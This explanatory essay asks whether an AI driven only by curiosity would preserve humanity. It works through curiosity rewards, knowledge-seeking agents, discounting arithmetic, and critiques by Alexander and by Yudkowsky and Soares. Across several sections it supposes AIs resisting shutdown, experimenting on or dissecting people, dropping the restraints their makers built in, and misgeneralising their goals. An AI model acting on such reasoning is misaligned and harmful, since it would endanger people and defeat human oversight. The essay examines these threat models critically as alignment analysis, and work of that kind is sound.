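In reinforcement learning, a machine tries actions, gets a number called a reward after each one, and learns to choose the actions that bring the most reward. Programmers usually reward it for doing a task, such as scoring points in a game. To make it curious, they reward it for learning instead. In *Driven by Compression Progress*, Schmidhuber (2008) describes three versions of this that he and his colleagues tried in the 1990s.

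In the first, from 1990, the reward was the machine's *prediction error*. The machine predicts what it will observe next, and its reward is the distance between the prediction and what it then observes:

reward = |prediction − observation|

Schmidhuber hoped that a large error would mark something the machine had yet to learn. In the 1991 version the reward was *learning progress*, which is how much the error falls once the machine has adjusted to the observation:

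reward = error before learning − error after learning

In the 1995 version it was *information gain*. The machine considers many hypotheses about the world and gives each a probability. Its reward measures how much an observation changes those probabilities:

reward = Σ p′(h) log₂ [p′(h) / p(h)]

Here p(h) is the probability of hypothesis h before the observation, p′(h) is its probability afterwards, and Σ means adding up over all the hypotheses. The total is in bits, and it is zero if the observation changes none of the probabilities.

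Suppose a coin is either fair or has two heads, and a machine gives each possibility a probability of 0.5. The first toss comes up tails, so the coin must be fair. The probability of "fair" has risen from 0.5 to 1, and the information gain is log₂(1/0.5) = 1 bit. The machine has nothing left to learn about the coin, so later tosses bring no information gain. But it still can't predict them, so if its reward were prediction error, it could keep earning reward for as long as it kept tossing.

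| What the machine watches | Prediction error | Learning progress | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A pattern it is learning | Pays for now | Pays for now | Pays for now |
| A pattern it fully understands | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| Random noise | Pays for ever | Fades towards nothing | Nothing, once it knows the odds |

Learning progress is hard to measure on noise, because a single random observation can make a machine look as if it has improved. *Curiosity-Critic* (Bhaskara and Wang, 2026) adds a second network that estimates how much error will remain when the machine has learned all it can. It subtracts this estimate from the current error, so the machine is rewarded only for error it can still remove. In a small simulated world where some events followed rules and others were random, this machine learned faster than machines that sought out prediction error or places they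 had rarely visited, and its final predictions were better.

Schmidhuber writes that such a machine will also get bored by anything that seems likely to stay unpredictable, or that takes more effort to learn than something else would. So humans would interest it only while it was still getting better at predicting them.

### Television and death

In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) trained AI agents in 54 simulated environments, including 48 Atari games. The agents' only reward was the error in their predictions of what would happen next, and they received neither the score nor any signal that a game had ended. One version still outscored a random player in 75% of the Atari games, and another agent got through eleven levels of *Super Mario Bros*.

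The machines also learned to stay alive, because dying sent them back to the start of the game, which they had seen so often that they could predict it. Burda and colleagues write that to such a machine death is "to be avoided only if it is boring".

This partly supports Musk's argument, because the machines protected something valuable, their lives in the games, without being told to. But they would have had a reason to die if death had led somewhere new. Burda and colleagues also suspect that curiosity works well in games because designers arrange new things to lead players onward. The universe has no such designer, and even in some games the curious machine did worse than one that acted at random.

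They then built a maze with a reward in the last of its nine rooms, and added a television that the machine could switch to random channels. Machines learned the maze much more slowly with the television there, although some eventually reached the reward consistently. *BAMDP Shaping* (2024) explains that watching the television adds no useful information, but the prediction error never falls. It also describes a reward that would stop a machine from watching a few pictures in random order but could still trap it in front of an endless series of new ones.

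An AI that sought prediction error might value humans for being unpredictable, but it might value static on a screen more, because static is harder to predict and much easier to make.

### Agents that seek knowledge

Other researchers have studied ideal versions of curious machines, which consider every world a computer could simulate. Orseau proposed the first of these in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* (2011). It needs no teacher, and its only goal is to explore its world completely. According to *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), seeking surprising observations and seeking information are the same thing in a world without chance. Where there is chance, an agent that seeks surprises gets distracted by noise, like the machine in front of the television.

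*Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments* (Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter, 2013) describes an agent designed to seek information gain. *AIXIJS* (Aslanides, 2017) compares simple versions of this agent and of agents that seek surprises, using a simulated maze with a source of noise. The surprise-seeking agents stayed with the noise and stopped exploring, while the information-seeking agent explored the maze normally.

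No computer can run the ideal agents exactly. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proves that a computer can approximate them if they plan for a limited period, though it can't calculate how close the approximation is. A real curious AI might therefore behave differently from the ideal agents that the proofs describe.

Two of these proofs and arguments favour Musk. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau imagined a device that lets an agent replace its observations with anything it likes. An agent that wants reward will use the device to give itself the maximum reward, and one that wants to make correct predictions will feed itself something predictable and ignore the world. They argue that an agent that wants knowledge will not keep using the device, because it learns nothing from observations it made up.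 It will therefore stay interested in the real world, which includes humans.

Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter also proved that their agent avoids actions that would trap it permanently. It does so out of curiosity alone, because a trap would end its learning. This is the best formal support for the idea that a curious AI would be careful with anything it could not easily get back, including humanity.

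But a trap in this sense cuts the agent off from nearly everything it might learn. If humans died out, an AI would lose one subject and still have the rest of the universe to study. The proof doesn't rule out an agent giving up one subject to learn more about others. Ring and Orseau's agent also tries to survive so that it can keep learning, which could make it treat people who might switch it off as a danger.

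### Trying everything once more

Schmidhuber wrote in 2008 that he was ignoring the possibility that curiosity might be harmful and "kill the cat". Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, studied this possibility in agents that explore to find reward. They considered an agent guaranteed, in any computable world, to eventually do as well as any agent could from the position it has put itself in. They proved that such an agent is certain to end up either destroyed or unable to destroy itself, unless its world offers almost perfect reward for ever.

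Suppose the agent has tried something dangerous ten times and decides never to do it again. In some possible world, everything so far would have looked the same, but an eleventh try would bring perfect reward forever. The agent can't rule out that it is in that world, so it can keep its guarantee only by trying again. The same is true after every later try. If each try has a 1% chance of destroying the agent, it has a 37% chance of surviving a hundred tries and a less than 1% chance of surviving five hundred.

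The proof applies to any event the agent would observe if it happened, and the death of the last human could be one. An agent that explored this thoroughly would eventually see that event happen or lose the power to cause it.

A sensible AI would not need the guarantee. One of the three researchers wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough, but he never tested it. An agent that weighs probabilities can also decide to stop exploring. In one of the researchers' examples, an agent can take a safe reward worth 0.5 or try an action that failed at step 100. It now estimates a 1 in 103 chance that the action will ever work. Even if success would bring the maximum reward of 1, another try is worth at most about 0.455, so the agent takes the safe reward.

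That agent stops exploring because it would lose reward by continuing. An AI that wanted only knowledge would have no other reward to lose, so it would stop only if it expected to lose more knowledge from an experiment than it gained.

Cohen and colleagues also designed a safer agent, Mentee, which never explores by itself. It lets a mentor, who could be a human, choose the action, and is more likely to do this when it expects to learn a lot. They proved that Mentee eventually does at least as well as its mentor and asks for help less and less often. Mentee is safe because it defers to its mentor about experiments, so it is safe only if the mentor is careful.

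### A specimen now or a living population

An example with invented numbers shows when a learner would keep a population alive. Suppose that killing it for specimens yields 20 units of knowledge at once and nothing afterwards, while leaving it alone yields 1 unit this year and 1 in every later year. A learner that prefers to know things sooner multiplies the value of knowledge by a discount factor, d, for each year it has to wait. The living population is then worth

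1 + d + d² + d³ + … = 1/(1 − d)

With a discount factor of 0.9, this is 10, so the specimens are worth more. At 0.99 it is 100, so a learner this patient keeps the population alive. The two choices are equally good at 0.95.

But an AI may learn less from a population each year. If the value of what it learns falls by 10% a year, the total at a discount factor of 0.99 is 1/(1 − 0.99 × 0.9), or about 9 times the first year's value.

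| Discount factor | Novelty | Value of the living population | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | Constant | 10 | Specimens |
| 0.99 | Constant | 100 | Living population |
| 0.99 | Falls 3% a year | 25 | Living population |
| 0.99 | Falls 10% a year | 9 | Specimens |

Making the learner more patient would not save the population in the last row. Even if the learner valued all future years equally, it would get only 10 units from that population.

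The learner could also watch the population first and kill it later. With a discount factor of 0.99, delaying the specimens by a year reduces their value by 1% of 20 units, or 0.2, so the learner should wait as long as the living population yields more than 0.2 units a year. If novelty falls by 10% a year, the yield stays above that level for sixteen years. Watching for sixteen years and then killing the population yields about 25 units, compared with 20 for killing it at once and 9 for never killing it. So a patient AI might look after people well for a long time and still be unsafe.

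The same calculation provides the strongest argument for safety. If novelty levelled off above 0.2 units a year, the learner would never take the specimens. People have children, invent things and would react to the AI, so they might well go on teaching it at least that much. A more patient AI would need even less novelty to leave the specimens alone.

Whether humans could keep supplying an AI with new knowledge forever depends on what it counts as knowledge. Cohen and colleagues point out that an agent seeking information gain usually has only a finite amount to gain, since it starts with finite uncertainty. That amount could be enormous, but the agent must eventually learn less each year. Once it knew how likely people were to do each thing, it would also gain nothing from seeing what they did, just as it gains nothing from seeing how a fair coin lands. Musk expects his AI to want to see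 where humanity goes next. For that, the AI would have to value the facts of history themselves, and not just the laws behind them.

The example also assumes that taking specimens wipes out the population. More than eight billion people are alive, so an AI could dissect thousands without threatening humanity's survival, but this would be terrible for the people it dissected.

### Fruit flies and control groups

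The blogger Scott Alexander answered Musk in July 2023 in *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* on his blog Astral Codex Ten. He likes the goal of understanding the universe but thinks it can't be the whole plan for keeping people safe. Scientists are curious about fruit flies, he writes, but this "rarely ends well for the fruit flies".

A defender of Musk could reply that fruit flies are in no danger as a species. Laboratories kill them freely because they are cheap and easy to replace. This is a fair answer if the question is whether humanity would survive, but Alexander also worries about what happens to the people being studied.

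He suggests that an AI might let half of humanity flourish and make the other half suffer as a control group. The AI could instead compare people who already live in different conditions, which would also avoid disturbing them and spoiling the data, as flipper bands did with the penguins. But comparing groups that already differ rarely proves what caused the difference. The researchers on Possession Island chose at random which penguins to band for this reason, and a curious AI would have the same reason to experiment on people.

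Alexander also expects an AI to get bored. Scientists have sometimes made colonies of rats very happy to see what would happen, then gone back to experiments such as timing how long rats swim before they drown. An AI might not need living humans, because it could dissect a few thousand people, work out the general principles and run simulations. The simulated people might be as crude as the citizens in the computer game *SimCity*, who are little more than sets of preferences about traffic.

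The best reply is that a simulation has to be checked against real people. Jeremy Thomas could not fully test his explanation of the large blue's extinction without releasing living butterflies. Similarly, an AI that had killed everyone could not find out where its model of humans was wrong, so it would have a reason to keep some people as long as it doubted the model. But it would need fewer of them as the model improved, and it might never care about the details the model left out.

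### Better uses for the same matter

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, think an AI could find humans interesting and still kill them. In *Won't AI find us fascinating or historically important?*, on the book's website, they argue that there will always be far more interesting ways to use the same matter and energy. The AI might build other minds to study, and hardly any set of values would make humans the most fascinating minds possible.

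In the earlier example, suppose that people yield 1 unit of knowledge a year and that something else made with the same resources would yield 2. At a discount factor of 0.99, people are worth 100 and the alternative is worth 200. Greater patience raises both values in the same proportion, so it doesn't protect people from an AI that could learn more by using their resources for something else.

Yudkowsky and Soares use symmetry as an example in *Humans Are Almost Never the Most Efficient Solution*. Humans are symmetrical and make symmetrical things such as car wheels, but an AI that loved symmetry could make much more of it by rearranging our atoms. Even if it liked only human symmetry, it would probably clone the most symmetrical person and store the copies using few resources. Farmers keep hens alive because they have no better way to get eggs, yet many hens live in terrible conditions,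 and farmers have bred some chickens with breasts so big that the birds cannot walk.

This comparison is weaker for knowledge than for symmetry. An AI that valued symmetry could fill a galaxy with copies of one perfect object, but an AI that valued knowledge would learn almost nothing from a second copy. It would want variety, and might have to study a great many other things before it had a better use for the matter that people take up. It would also have plenty of other matter to use, since Jupiter alone has more than three hundred times the mass of the Earth. Musk gave much the same answer when Dwarkesh Patel asked him why an AI would not turn humans into something more interesting.

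But besides their own atoms, people need a planet with sunlight, breathable air and a bearable temperature, and an AI would have to give up more to leave these alone as its industry grew. An AI that wanted variety might also keep only a small sample of people. The comparison with hens still applies to that sample, since the AI would have no reason to make people happier or freer unless this made them more informative. It might find free people more informative, as field scientists learn more about natural behaviour from wild gorillas than from caged ones, but this depends on what it wants to know.

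Yudkowsky and Soares also consider an AI that values humans as part of its own history. It might preserve people's brains or record the arrangement of their atoms in a file. They imagine that distant aliens might one day buy a copy and keep the digital humans in a zoo, where the humans could argue about whether everyone had really died. They don't consider this a happy ending. Museums similarly preserve skins of the extinct great auk, though a file that could run as a simulation would preserve far more.

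They conclude that an AI would keep people alive and well only if it cared about them "at least a little". They base this on reasoning about what AIs would want, but the historical rescues suggest the same conclusion.

### Training that misses its target

All this assumes that engineers can make an AI curious in the way they intend. Alexander doubts it, because they would have to reward actions that look curious, and several goals could produce the same actions. An AI might explore jungles and the moons of Neptune because its goal was to know where every atom in the solar system was. Once it was powerful enough, it might destroy the solar system, since empty space is easy to know completely. Ring and Orseau's prediction-seeking agent has the same fault, because it can succeed by simplifying what it observes.

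Alexander also guessed that most formal definitions of curiosity would favour something that people find very boring, such as random noise. He was right about prediction error, but Bhaskara and Wang, along with the designers of knowledge-seeking agents, have largely fixed that fault. His broader guess may still be right, as the television with endless new pictures suggests.

Yudkowsky and Soares think Musk's company has already shown how hard the training is. In *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, they recall that its model Grok called itself "MechaHitler" after the company told it not to avoid politically incorrect claims if it could support them. Musk later complained that Grok had been too eager to please. The incident shows that telling a chatbot to be truthful can go badly wrong, but it is weak evidence about better training methods or more capable AIs.

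Musk could reply that every plan for AI has this problem, and Alexander agrees that it is no worse for Musk's company in general. But he points out that people could tell an obedient AI to stop if it turned out to be dangerous, and would lose that power over an AI whose only goal was curiosity. This is an advantage of obedience if people can keep a superintelligence obedient. Musk thinks they can't, which is why he wants it to have good values of its own.

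### Which of the historical conditions would an AI share?

The collectors who did the most damage could use dead animals. An AI would at first need living people to answer many of its questions, since a dead body can't show what the person would have done next. That need would give the AI a reason to protect people, but better techniques make dead specimens more useful. Geneticists can now read DNA from a great auk's skin and learn much that nineteenth-century naturalists couldn't. An AI that could scan a brain and simulate it might learn almost as much from the scan as from the living person, so its reason to protect people could disappear as it improved.

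Rollo Beck shot nine of eleven caracaras because he thought the birds were common. An AI would be unlikely to make that mistake about people, but it could use an accurate count to work out the smallest number of humans it needed.

The elephant seals survived partly because many of them were at sea, where collectors couldn't reach them. Humans would have no such refuge from an AI. Nearly all of them live on one planet, and an AI that could travel through space could also reach a colony on Mars.

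A single AI in control of the world would not have to worry that a rival would take its specimens first. Several competing AIs might reason, as the museums did, that restraint by any one of them would save nobody. Even a single AI might practise salvage collecting if it expected humans to destroy themselves. Suppose the living population yields 1 unit of knowledge a year, but the AI thinks there is a 10% chance each year that a war or a plague will kill everyone. With a discount factor of 0.99, the population is again worth only about 9 units, so the AI would scan everyone now, even if that killed them. But the AI could be wrong about the danger, as Charles Townsend and A. W. Anthony were when they shot the elephant seals.

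Gentle methods would probably be much cheaper for an AI than for biologists, which is one of the better reasons for optimism. Some biologists kept banding penguins partly because bands cost less than antennas, while an AI could learn a great deal from cameras, medical records and conversation. But an AI that wanted to know how people behave when they are starving would have no gentle way to find out.

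Outside rules protected several species, and judges and officials made the condor's rescuers justify themselves. Musk expects people to lose control of AI, and if he is right, no human court could overrule an AI. People could still build restraints into an AI before then, such as Mentee's habit of leaving experiments to its mentor. They would then depend on the AI keeping those restraints, and curiosity alone would give it no reason to do so.

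Every clear rescue involved people who wished to save the species. An epistemically motivated AI would lack that wish, because by definition its only final goal is knowledge. Alfred Newton and Carl Akeley came to care about animals they had set out to collect, but both could already feel sympathy. Studying humans would not necessarily have that effect on an AI that started with no sympathy. Real AIs, however, learn from human writing and might pick up some concern for people from it. Their makers can also try to train that concern into them.
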